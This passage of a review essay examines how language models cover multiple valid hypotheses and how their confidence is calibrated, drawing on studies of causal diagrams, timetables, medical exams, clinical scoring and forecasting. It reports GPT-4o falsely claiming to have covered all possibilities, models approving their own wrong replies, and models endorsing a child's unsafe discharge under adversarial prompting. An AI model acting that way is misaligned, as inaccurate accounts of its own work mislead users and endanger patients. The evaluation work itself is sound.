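| 1 | A→B, A→C | Nothing |
| 2 | A→B, B→C | C |
| 3 | A→B, B→C, A→C | C |
| 4 | A→C, C→B | Nothing |
| 5 | A→C, C→B, A→B | Nothing |

The experimenter then perturbs B, and C changes. Only diagrams 2 and 3 still fit the results. Perturbing C would not separate them, because under both diagrams nothing else would change. They differ only in whether A also affects C directly. Testing this would require holding B fixed while perturbing A, and the puzzles do not include experiments of that kind. Someone might prefer diagram 2 because it is simpler, but that preference comes from the prior, not the results.

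### Validity, uniqueness and recovery

In most tests, the model makes as many proposals as there are valid hypotheses. Validity is the share of proposals that fit the results. Uniqueness is the share that differ from every earlier proposal, whether or not they are valid. Recovery is the share of all valid hypotheses that the model finds, which is the coverage measure described earlier.

Suppose that after the first experiment a model proposes diagram 1, diagram 2, diagram 1 again, diagram 3, and a diagram whose only arrow is A→B. All but the last fit the result, so validity is 80%. All but the repeat differ from earlier proposals, so uniqueness is also 80%. The model found three of the five valid diagrams, so recovery is 60%. The difference between validity and recovery, 20 percentage points, is the share of proposals that were valid but repeated.

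A model can have perfect validity and still miss most of the valid hypotheses. If it makes N independent proposals and proposes a particular hypothesis with probability p each time, the chance of finding that hypothesis is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Expected recovery is the average of these chances across the valid hypotheses. A model that proposes diagram 1 90% of the time and each of the other four 2.5% of the time would find, on average, 30% of the diagrams in five proposals and only 77% in fifty. A model that picked evenly among the five would find an average of 67% in five proposals.

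### Results on diagrams, towers and inheritance rules

In the second task, the model is shown a grid of block towers from above and proposes a height for each tower. The hardest original setting has three towers of one to three blocks each, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrangements. In the third task, the model is told whether a trait appears in the offspring of particular parents and proposes a rule such as "the mother has it and the father does not". The table shows the hardest original setting of each task.

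| Model | Diagrams: valid | Diagrams: recovered | Towers: valid | Towers: recovered | Rules: valid | Rules: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 99.2% | 100% | 98.8% | 65.1% | 48.0% |
| Grok-4 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 95.1% | 52.2% | 47.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.2% | 79.5% | 99.0% | 85.2% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 59.3% | 51.1% | 62.3% | 48.7% | 36.9% | 23.8% |
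| GPT-4o | 72.8% | 6.7% | 19.4% | 14.3% | 68.1% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.4% | 2.3% | 10.5% | 6.0% | 66.6% | 11.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that even frontier reasoning models show pronounced mode collapse, repeatedly proposing the same few hypotheses. GPT-4o's diagrams fit that description, since most were valid but very few were new. The reasoning models' results mostly don't fit it. GPT-5, Grok-4 and Gemini found nearly all the diagrams and towers. Claude Opus 4 missed about half the diagrams, mainly because 41% of its proposals contradicted the results, while only 8% were valid repeats. On the rules, 48% of Gemini's proposals were invalid and only 5% were valid repeats. GPT-5 had more valid repeats, at 17%, but an even larger share of its proposals were invalid.

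The better evidence for the claim comes from larger puzzles, with 160 valid diagrams or 125 valid tower arrangements. GPT-5, Gemini and Grok-4 still made only valid proposals, but they recovered 58% to 72% of the diagrams and 65% to 79% of the arrangements, missing the rest only because they repeated themselves. Even Grok-4, which had the lowest result at 58%, proposed 92 different diagrams rather than repeating a few. Picking independently and uniformly at random would recover about 63% of sets this large, and five of the six results are above that.

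That comparison may make the models look better than they are, because they probably saw their own earlier proposals. The paper calls the proposals independent in one place but describes giving the model its history in another. The results on small puzzles suggest that the models did see their history, since 27 independent, uniformly random picks would include all 27 tower arrangements only about once in 40 billion attempts. A model that can see its earlier proposals doesn't need to repeat any of them, so the strongest models' failure seems to be losing track of a long list rather than being unable to think of alternatives.

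A case from real biology also gives little support for collapse. Given results from 13 experiments that knocked out yeast genes singly or in pairs, GPT-5 and Grok-4 recovered every valid hypothesis, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini recovered 86%. The other three models proposed no valid hypotheses. The percentages imply that there were only seven valid hypotheses.

### Complicated rules and claims to have found everything

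All seven models strongly preferred simple rules, and in the hardest setting none found a valid inheritance rule with four or five logical operators. Whether this matters depends on what counts as a different hypothesis. "The mother has it" always gives the same prediction as "the mother has it, and the mother or the father has it", but the scoring counts them as two hypotheses because they could stand for different mechanisms.

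In one puzzle, a single observation left 40 valid rules. Two parents who each have or lack a trait make four possible cases, and the observation fixed the outcome of one. Each of the other three has two possible outcomes, so the 40 rules give at most eight different sets of predictions. A model could therefore miss most of the rules and still cover every set of predictions.

That puzzle also provides the study's only evidence of how complete the models thought their lists were. GPT-4o falsely claimed to have covered the possibilities after finding 9 of the 40. Gemini and Grok-4 stopped at 23 and 22 on the grounds that those were enough, which is not a claim to have found them all. This evidence is weak because the researchers sorted the models' reasons by searching for keywords.

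Simple ways of getting more variety did not reliably help on the rules. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, had no consistent effect. With three times as many proposals, Claude's recovery rose by 1.8 points and Gemini's fell by 9.9. Adding proposals to the same run cannot lower recovery, so Gemini's drop must come from differences between runs.

Asking separately for rules of each length worked better for some models. GPT-4o's recovery rose from 5% to 14%, and Grok-4, which had found none of the complicated rules, found 17% of them. But DeepSeek-R1's recovery fell from 26% to 6%. The researchers also divided the proposals among the lengths according to how many valid rules there were of each length, which nobody would know in a real investigation.

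### Timetables, subset sums and stated confidence

*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures confidence, which HypoSpace does not. In its test, MuSoBench, a model has to list every solution to a problem and then rate its confidence from 0 to 100. All of these solutions are correct, whereas only one of the causal diagrams is true.

In one problem, the task is to find every valid timetable for three courses. Course 0 can meet at time 3 or 4, course 1 at time 0 or 4, and course 2 at time 3 or 4. Each course has its own room, but courses 0 and 1 share a teacher, so they cannot both meet at time 4. That leaves three ways to schedule those two courses, and each works with either time for course 2, so there are six timetables. In the other kind of problem, the task is to find every subset of a list of numbers that adds up to a target. One example has ten numbers,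 a target of 62 and five solutions, including 14 + 48 and 22 + 40.

The test has 1,000 timetable problems and 700 subset problems, grouped by their number of solutions. Guan and colleagues compared short reasoning in Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini with long reasoning in Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. Only Qwen3-8B was tested in both modes, so differences between the other models may not come from reasoning length alone.

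The measure of overconfidence is an expected calibration error (ECE) that compares stated confidence with recall, the share of all solutions that the model found. On timetables, the ECE was above 0.78 in all three model families with short reasoning, so confidence and recall differed by more than 78 percentage points on average. Long reasoning lowered the ECE by at least 0.18 in every family. It fell below 0.10 for o4-mini but stayed above 0.56 for the two open models.

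When the models reasoned at length, their confidence fell as the problems became more complex, but with short reasoning it stayed high even as recall dropped sharply. The researchers also interrupted long reasoning at several points and found that additional rounds of reflection raised recall and lowered confidence.

Some solutions may be missing because the researchers limited each reply to 20,480 tokens. Each timetable needs its own table, and a few hundred tables could reach that limit, especially if the model's reasoning counted towards it. A model that ran out of room would have low recall even if it could have found the rest. It should still have reported low confidence that its list was complete, if the question was about completeness.

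### What confidence in a list refers to

MuSoBench prompts the model to rate its "confidence in the proposed answer". This could mean the probability that the listed solutions are right, the probability that the list is complete, or the share of valid solutions found. MuSoBench scores every rating as if it meant the share found.

A stated probability that a list is complete should match how often such lists are complete, but MuSoBench compares it with average recall, the share of solutions found. Suppose a model finds nine of ten solutions on every problem and states a 90% probability that each list is complete. MuSoBench would score it as perfectly calibrated, although none of its lists is complete. Now suppose the model finds every solution on half the problems and 80% of the solutions on the other half, but can't tell which problems are in which half. If it states a 50% probability of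 completeness for every list, it is perfectly calibrated, but MuSoBench would score it as underconfident by 40 points because its average recall is 90%.

Conclusions about Qwen3-8B with long reasoning depend heavily on how one interprets its figures. Its average confidence is estimated by adding the ECE to recall, which assumes that confidence was always too high.

| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning | Timetables | Subset sums |
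|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence (estimate) | 87% | 90% |
| Listed solutions that were right | 55% | 86% |
| Share of all solutions found | 10% | 21% |
| Lists that were complete | At most 10% | At most 21% |

The last row follows from the one above it because a complete list has 100% recall. If 30% of the lists had been complete, average recall would have been at least 30%.

On timetables, Qwen was badly overconfident under all three interpretations. On subset sums, its confidence was close to the share of listed solutions that were correct, so it may have referred to that share rather than to what the researchers scored. If it referred to whether the lists were complete, Qwen was at least as overconfident as MuSoBench's figure suggests. Asking about correctness and completeness separately would show which one the confidence referred to.

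*SeekerGym* (2026) comes closer to this, because it asks models gathering information to estimate what share of it they have found, and compares the estimate with the true share. All the models overestimated when they had found almost nothing, partly because an estimate cannot fall below zero. But Gemini 2.0 Flash made a much larger error at that stage, often reporting that it was nearly finished. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, rarely reported being nearly finished, even when little remained to find. Larger reasoning models needed the least correction.

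### A reminder and 32 attempts

Guan and colleagues also prompted short-reasoning models to search further by adding "Wait, there may be other solutions" after their first answer. The models then found more solutions, and a larger share of the solutions they listed were correct. Calibration improved slightly on timetables but not on subset sums. The reminder is also a hint, because the first list was nearly always incomplete in these problems. The same reminder would be misleading after a complete list.

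When asked more neutrally to recheck their answers, the models found almost no new solutions. With short reasoning, they found at most 0.3% of the solutions they had not listed before. With long reasoning, they found 0.5% to 3%. Guan and colleagues describe the long-reasoning models as far more capable of discovery, but this is true only relative to the short-reasoning models.

Pooling solutions from repeated attempts was more effective. Qwen3-8B made 32 attempts at each problem with long reasoning, and the researchers combined all the different solutions into one list, weighting confidence by how often each solution appeared. Recall rose from 10% to 50% on timetables and from 21% to 51% on subset sums, but on subset sums the share of listed solutions that were correct fell from 86% to 73%.

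ECE fell much less, from 0.77 to 0.64 on timetables and from 0.68 to 0.65 on subset sums. Pooled confidence must have been too low on some problems, because with average recall at 50%, even a model that was always 100% confident would have an ECE of only 0.50. Weighting by frequency may be the reason, since it gives little confidence to a correct solution that appears in only a few attempts.

These problems are large but easy for a computer. The researchers found the solutions with a standard search program, and a model that can run code could write a similar one. The model could then justify high confidence by showing that the search had covered every possibility.

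### An explanation based on attention

Guan and colleagues propose that overconfidence arises when a model settles too early on a narrow set of reasoning paths, which they call cognitive rigidity. As evidence, they measured the entropy of the attention weights in Qwen3-8B. These weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one, and their entropy is higher when attention is spread more widely.

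The researchers' heading for this result links reduced overconfidence to low entropy in the middle layers, but the text below it reports higher entropy there with long reasoning, the less overconfident mode. Only the text fits the hypothesis. In the deepest layers, short reasoning had the higher entropy, which the researchers interpret as late uncertainty after a narrow search.

Even if the text is right, the evidence is preliminary. It comes from one small model, and long and short reasoning produce different text, a difference that could change attention by itself. A model could also spread its attention over many words without considering many solutions. A stronger test would change the attention directly and measure whether the model then found more solutions or lowered its confidence.

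### When correct answers disagree

People often want just one valid answer, and a model can be underconfident in its answer because it knows several. If confidence is measured by agreement between samples, two different correct answers count as disagreement, as in the headache-drug example. Wang and colleagues studied this with MACE, a set of 12,000 questions that each have one, two, four or six correct answers.

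The experiment varied the number of correct answers with little change to the wording of the questions. For example, a question might ask for one person who won a certain award between two given years, and widening the range increases the number of correct answers. With more correct answers, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose, but agreement among its sampled answers fell.

This problem can be worse for models that can produce more of the correct answers. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, agreement fell by 15 points for Llama 3.1 70B but only 6 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and by 18 points for GPT-4o but only 4 for GPT-4o mini. Size does not fully explain the difference, since agreement fell by only 6 points for Qwen2.5-72B.

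Sampling agreement is most poorly calibrated when a set mixes questions that have one correct answer with questions that have several, as ordinary use does. An agreement of 0.4 may mean that the model is guessing at a single fact or that it knows three good answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, the expected calibration error (ECE) of sampling agreement was 0.086 on questions with one correct answer and 0.270 on the full mixture.

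### Adding up the probabilities of several answers

Wang and colleagues propose a correction called Semantic Confidence Aggregation, which samples several answers and adds up their token probabilities. If a model gives "ibuprofen" a probability of 0.5 and "acetaminophen" 0.35, its confidence on the headache-drug question is 0.85. If the model is guessing, it will probably sample many different answers with tiny probabilities, so the total stays low. The method can leave out answers below a threshold, but this made almost no difference.

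The table shows the AUROC of each kind of confidence for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Measure of confidence | One correct answer | Mixture of one, two, four and six |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence in one answer | 0.584 | 0.558 |
| Stated confidence when asked for several guesses | 0.607 | 0.484 |
| Token probability, adjusted for length | 0.809 | 0.738 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Added probabilities | 0.805 | 0.767 |

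Adding probabilities was the best method on the mixture, but only by 0.014 AUROC. It did worse there than on questions with one answer. With Qwen2.5-72B, its lead over the next-best method was 0.009. AUROC does not measure calibration, so a summed probability of 0.85 may not mean an 85% chance of being right. The method also needs access to token probabilities.

The second row of the table shows a drawback of asking for several guesses. On questions with six correct answers, the average confidence in the top guess was 57%, compared with 82% on questions with one. The model apparently divided its confidence among answers that could all be correct. On the mixture, this confidence was no better than chance at identifying right answers.

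This method uses the total probability of the sampled answers to measure confidence. When Wang and colleagues rescaled those probabilities to sum to 1 before adding them, every question got a confidence of 1 and AUROC fell to 0.5. Rescaling helped when only one of several rival answers could be right, but here it removes the differences in total probability that the method depends on.

But adding the probabilities is wrong when only one of the answers can be right. For the late parcel, the correct probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 would add up to 1, so the method would give full confidence to an answer that has an even chance of being wrong. This flaw did not hurt the results on single-answer questions, perhaps because a model that does not know a fact usually spreads its guesses over many unlikely answers instead of two or three likely ones. A diagnosis or a causal explanation often does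 have two or three likely candidates, so a system using this method would first have to work out whether more than one of them could be right.

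## Medical questions with no correct option or too little information

Some questions have no correct option, and others omit facts needed to choose one. Answering them anyway is premature closure, a recognised cause of diagnostic error. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) found premature closure in all five leading models they tested.

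### Exams, patients' questions and unsafe requests

The researchers took 500 questions from MedQA, which resembles the US medical licensing exam, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on more than 60 African medical schools. They deleted the correct option from half the questions in each set and shuffled the two halves together. They prompted models to select the best answer or abstain if no option was appropriate. Picking any option on an altered question counted as premature closure.

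The open-ended part used 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written grading criteria, and 191 adversarial requests that physicians designed to draw out unsafe answers. Here premature closure meant giving confident or specific guidance when the model should have asked for details, expressed doubt, directed the patient to urgent care or refused.

The table shows the rate of premature closure with an ordinary prompt and, after the arrow, with a safety prompt.

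| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, altered | 81% → 65% | 78% → 53% | 55% → 48% | 64% → 42% | 75% → 29% |
| AfriMed-QA, altered | 82% → 66% | 74% → 48% | 53% → 45% | 68% → 47% | 73% → 34% |
| HealthBench | 25% → 19% | 45% → 38% | 34% → 28% | 21% → 16% | 24% → 16% |
| Adversarial requests | 59% → 51% | 91% → 82% | 77% → 62% | 74% → 54% | 90% → 76% |

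With the ordinary prompt, the models' average rate of premature closure was about 70% on both exams, 30% on HealthBench and 78% on the adversarial requests. The HealthBench average includes 250 control questions that gave enough information for a direct answer. If none of the answers to those counted as premature closure, the rate on the other 611 questions was about 42%.

Handler and colleagues see a broad tendency for models to answer when it would be safer not to. But the models rank differently from test to test, which looks more like several separate tendencies than one. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most likely to pick an invalid exam option and the least likely to comply with an adversarial request, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the exams and second worst on HealthBench.

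### Danger signs and missing details

Physicians had tagged 361 of the HealthBench questions as lacking necessary context. Rates of premature closure ranged from 73% to 96% on the 181 that seemed low-risk, and from 5% to 36% on the 180 that might be urgent. Handler and colleagues conclude that models react to explicit signs of danger but not to missing information when nothing sounds alarming. This would be a serious weakness, because many of patients' real questions are vague and seem harmless.

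The two rates are not directly comparable, however, because the pass conditions differed. The model had to ask for clarification on low-risk questions and recommend urgent care on urgent ones. A model that sent everyone with chest pain to hospital would therefore pass the urgent cases without detecting that information was missing. The urgent cases show that models recognise danger, and the low-risk cases show that they rarely ask questions. Scoring both groups on both conditions would show whether danger also makes models more likely to detect missing information.

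The ordinary prompt also called for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which discourages models from asking questions. An answer can count as premature closure without settling on one hypothesis. For example, when a patient mentioned recurrent hand tremors and little else, Grok 3 listed possible causes in detail and gave interim advice before recommending follow-up. It should have asked for more information, but it did not commit to a diagnosis.

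### What the safety prompt cost

On the exams, the safety prompt instructed models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The average rate of picking an invalid option fell from about 70% to 48%. Every model except Grok 3 lost little accuracy on the unaltered questions, with an average drop of one percentage point. Grok 3 improved most on invalid options but lost more accuracy. The drop in accuracy slightly understates how often the prompt made models abstain on answerable questions, because abstaining on a question the model would have got wrong doesn't lower accuracy.

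The open-ended safety prompt instructed models to recommend immediate care where needed and to express uncertainty instead of speculating. With this prompt, premature closure fell by 4 to 8 points on HealthBench and by 9 to 20 points on the adversarial requests, though every model still failed on more than half of those requests. The models did not become generally evasive, since they asked for clarification or recommended urgent care on about 3.5% of the control questions with either prompt.

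### Choosing an option without believing it

A model may pick an option to which it assigns a low probability. Exams normally reward a guess over a blank, and an instruction to select the best answer calls for comparing the available options. When the official answer is deleted, the remaining options are not necessarily equally bad, because a second-best treatment may still be defensible.

The effect of the safety prompt is some evidence that the models had little confidence in many of their choices. The prompt gave them no medical knowledge, yet they abstained on many more altered questions while losing few correct answers. They must have had some signal that distinguished the altered questions from those they could answer correctly.

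One adversarial request described a five-year-old with classic signs of appendicitis and told the model to write discharge notes. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the discharge with both prompts, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. Overconfidence in a diagnosis was clearly not the problem, so better calibration would not have prevented these endorsements.

The open-ended results, unlike the exam results, also depend on graders. The graders were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, two of the five models tested. The main figures use GPT-5.4's verdicts, and GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate on HealthBench. Agreement between the two graders was 0.685, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

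Handler and colleagues prompted the models to give a confidence from 0 to 1 with every exam answer, but they report no results for these ratings. The ratings would show whether a model was 95% sure of an invalid option or chose it with only 30% confidence. Asking the same question with and without its correct option would show whether removing that option lowers confidence.

*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating belief from choice. Five models read what was known so far about a patient and gave probabilities for four actions: self-care, non-urgent care, urgent care or asking for more information. Asking was correct at 37 of 135 decision points, but each model ranked it first at only 0 to 10 of those 37. One model, Jev, which returns probabilities over user-supplied options instead of writing text, chose to ask at 3 of the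 37. When the researchers asked it separately whether the information was sufficient, it flagged 36 of the 37 as insufficient, but also 54 of the 98 points where no clarification was needed.

Jev's probabilities contained information that was missing from its choices. The researchers used other cases to set a new threshold for each set of probabilities, aiming for at most 10% false alarms. Jev's original four-way probabilities then caught 17 of the 37 points with 16 false alarms, and those from the separate question caught 26 with 15. A different decision rule would therefore have prevented some of the hasty recommendations. But the probabilities were still poor, with Brier scores of 0.203 and 0.212 for whether clarification was needed, no better than the 0.199 from always stating 27%.

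### When missing facts cannot change the answer

A model that always abstained would score perfectly on the altered exam questions. A test that also detects needless abstention must include cases where some information is missing but the available information already settles the conclusion. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) builds such cases from 16 scoring systems that doctors use.

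One of these, the CHADS₂ score, estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75, and two for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk. If S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest totals that the missing facts allow, and T is the threshold, the conclusion is settled when

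S_min ≥ T or S_max < T

Here are three descriptions of a 65-year-old man with atrial fibrillation.

| What else the description says | Possible total | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure and an earlier stroke; no diabetes or heart failure | 3 | High risk |
| An earlier stroke | 2 to 5 | High risk |
| Nothing relevant | 0 to 5 | Unable to determine |

If the description mentions only the stroke, three yes-or-no facts are missing, and all eight combinations of them mean high risk. (Watanabe and colleagues print the range as 3 to 5, apparently a slip, but the answer is the same.) If the description mentions nothing relevant, 12 of the 16 possible combinations mean high risk. The reply should be definite only when every hypothesis compatible with the description leads to the same conclusion.

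Watanabe and colleagues tested eight models, each only on the scoring systems it could explain correctly. With complete descriptions and an ordinary prompt, every model was right at least 93% of the time. The table shows their accuracy with incomplete descriptions. The safety prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and warned that the user would be imprisoned and fined for mistakes.

| Model | Settled, ordinary prompt | Settled, safety prompt | Unsettled, ordinary prompt | Unsettled, safety prompt |
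|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 85% | 11% | 57% |
| o3-pro | 97% | 97% | 34% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 86% | 57% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 43% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 93% | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 62% | 64% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% | 89% | 32% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 72% | 62% | 69% |

Hasty conclusions were much more common than needless abstentions. In one case, though, GPT-5.2 needlessly abstained on a newborn's Apgar score because the description left out muscle tone. The other four items already totalled 7, the threshold for normal, and muscle tone could only add to that.

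Watanabe and colleagues found that models and prompts with higher accuracy on unsettled cases tended to have lower accuracy on settled ones. They conclude that reducing hasty conclusions inevitably increases needless abstention. Their results don't support "inevitably", because the safety prompt reduced hasty conclusions in all eight models, and six of them did not get worse on settled cases. However, each percentage is based on only 21 to 32 cases, so small differences are weak evidence.

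With step-by-step prompts, 102 of the models' 125 errors came from assuming plausible values for missing facts. For example, Gemini 3 Pro had to determine whether a case of pancreatitis was severe, which requires at least three points out of eight. Four items scored zero and four blood results were missing. The model's response stated that three of the four would have to be abnormal, described this as unlikely, and concluded that the criterion was not met.

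That may be a sound guess. If each missing result had an independent 20% chance of being abnormal, the chance of severe pancreatitis on this score would be only 3%. But the model could have replied "Unable to determine", and its definite answer rules out a possibility that a blood test could check. ClinDet-Bench requires logical certainty and collects no probabilities, so it cannot distinguish a well-founded guess from a careless one.

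As a rough check of confidence, each model saw its own reply in a separate session and judged whether it was correct. On unsettled cases with the ordinary prompt, the eight models approved 178 of their 226 replies (79%), although only 100 (44%) were right. Of the approved replies, 42% were right, so approval did not identify the better ones. o3-pro approved all 32 of its replies, of which 11 were right.

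### Probabilities over a list of diagnoses

Doctors often work with a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative recent study comparing the probabilities models assign across such lists with the true diagnoses. It used 70 cases of rare rheumatic diseases and conditions that resemble them, each with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses. The list included the true diagnosis in 52 cases, and random guessing would have been right in 9.6% of those.

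GPT-6 Sol, Gemma and Qwen stated their probabilities in text. The other models in the table returned a probability for each candidate directly, as Jev does.

| Model | Accuracy | Average probability of chosen diagnosis | ECE | AUROC | Right when at least 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 77% | 81% | 0.074 | 0.87 | 23 of 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 63% | 70% | 0.113 | 0.88 | 21 of 22 |
| Clef | 60% | 62% | 0.066 | 0.80 | 5 of 5 |
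| Jev | 50% | 66% | 0.174 | 0.74 | 11 of 13 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 40% | 73% | 0.331 | 0.81 | 11 of 15 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 40% | 67% | 0.313 | 0.62 | 1 of 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 61% | 0.301 | 0.57 | None |

With 52 answers in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of around 0.1, so the results for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Clef are compatible with good calibration. Microsoft-Decision-1 and the two small models were clearly overconfident. Jev's results show that good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. On 172 rheumatology exam questions in English, its average probability and its accuracy were both 91.9%, but on the case lists its average probability was 16 points higher than its accuracy.

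In the other 18 cases, the true diagnosis was missing from the list. When the researchers added "None of the above" as an option, GPT-6 Sol never chose it in these cases, and GPT-6 Luna chose it in four. But without that option, GPT-6 Sol gave its chosen diagnosis a probability of at least 90% in only 1 of the 18 cases, compared with 23 of the 52 where the true diagnosis was listed. The missing diagnosis may not be the only reason for this lower confidence. The candidates came from earlier AI systems, all of which had missed the true diagnosis in these 18 cases, so the cases were probably harder.

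These figures cover only the chosen diagnosis. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) collects probabilities for four diagnoses per case and found that several models gave substantial probability to clinically unacceptable diagnoses, even when they also listed a plausible one.

Models can also be underconfident in diagnosis. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* compared Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 on four blistering diseases of the mouth. Their Brier scores for the top diagnosis were similar, at 0.104 and 0.109, but Claude's ECE was 0.251 and Gemini's was 0.083. Claude was probably underconfident, because a model that was right 96% of the time while stating 71% confidence would have about the same scores.

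Fewer studies compare models' probabilities with clinicians'. Healio's *Artificial intelligence accurately estimates diagnosis probabilities* (2023) describes an early one, in which a chatbot estimated the probability of a diagnosis after a negative test result more accurately than clinicians did.

### Waiting for the next test result

A doctor can usually wait for more evidence, so the timing of a diagnosis matters as well as its probability. Feng, Lu and colleagues measured both in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026). They split 1,050 published case reports into about 26 observations each and revealed them one at a time. After each observation, the model could wait or end the case by choosing one of ten diagnoses. Three other models had marked the point at which only one diagnosis still fitted the evidence. The researchers also read the token probabilities of all ten diagnoses from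 a copy of the conversation, so that measuring them didn't affect the model's decision.

Models that had not yet answered at the marked point gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 70% to 86%, so they could often have answered correctly. But many models had answered before that point, and others kept waiting after it. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B answered too early in 37% of cases, and 73% of its answers were right. With reasoning, it answered too early in 94% of cases, and only 37% of its answers were right. All seven models tested both ways answered too early at least 94% of the time with reasoning. Reasoning greatly improved belief updating in ProteinWorld, but models there had to report probabilities after every result and could not end the investigation early.

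ECE also rose in all seven models when they used reasoning. Part of that increase may come from the measure, since written reasoning can inflate token probabilities.

When the researchers blocked answers until the marked point, accuracy rose by 30 to 48 percentage points in the cases that models had originally answered early. The test had no penalty for waiting, but a real patient may get worse in the meantime. Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, never gave a diagnosis in 60% of cases. These counted as errors, and its overall accuracy was 34%. Feng and colleagues then gave it reference notes on how to tell similar diseases apart and added a separate step to check the evidence before each answer. The share of cases without a diagnosis fell to 8%, and accuracy rose to 85%.

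## Forecasts and market questions that evidence cannot settle

A model that forecasts a future event cannot have seen the answer in its training data or find it in a search. The outcome becomes known a few weeks later. Forecasting is therefore a cleaner test of confidence than an exam. Unlike the Dutch-book tests on forecast questions described earlier, it shows whether the model's probabilities were accurate as well as coherent.

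### How ForecastBench scores a forecast

*ForecastBench* (Karger et al.), the best-known test of this kind, uses only questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are due. Each round now has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people have already put a probability on the event. A program generates the other half from databases of things like share prices and economic statistics.

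ForecastBench starts with the Brier score for each answer, which is the squared error of the forecast probability. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Forecasters answer different questions, so ForecastBench also adjusts for difficulty. For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market's probability on the day the forecasts were due. Suppose the market's probability is 80%, a forecaster's is 90%, and the event happens. The market's squared error is 0.04 and the forecaster's is 0.01, so the forecaster beat the market by 0.03.

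The benchmark subtracts each question's difficulty and adds back the average difficulty of all questions. As *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains, the leaderboard has since March 2026 converted the result into an index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(average adjusted Brier score))

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50.

### Models, the public and superforecasters

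The table compares superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, with the best AI system and the general public at three points. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists the 2024 figures, and the 2025 figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The last row converts index values for market questions back into Brier scores. The questions and the scoring changed over time, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

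| Date | Superforecasters | Best AI system | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.096 | 0.122 | 0.121 |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 | 22nd on the leaderboard |
| August 2026, market questions only | 0.060 | 0.055 | |

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on the benchmark. According to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the top AI system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for information and combines forecasts from several models. The system's overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41), and it ranked above them on market questions.

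The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and answered different questions from the current systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasting services, but the institute lists the same limitation.

Metaculus gives professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions in the same season, so their scores can be compared directly. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 0.26-point lead is not statistically significant, but four of the professionals still ranked above every individual AI system. The leading systems are mostly specialised, and Alexander (2026),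 in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them.

These results measure accuracy, which depends on both calibration and discrimination, so they don't show how well calibrated the underlying models are. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most of the winning systems also combine several forecasts, correct the result for calibration, and limit how close it can get to 0% or 100%, so their final forecasts are not a model's raw confidence.

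A system can also get its calibration by copying the market's probability. ForecastBench's prompts include that probability from ten days before the deadline, and the superforecasters saw it too. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, calculates that copying it on every market question would earn an index of 70.9. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so both improved on the market's probability. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the market's probability in the prompt and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%.

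### Forty share prices and a panel of indicators

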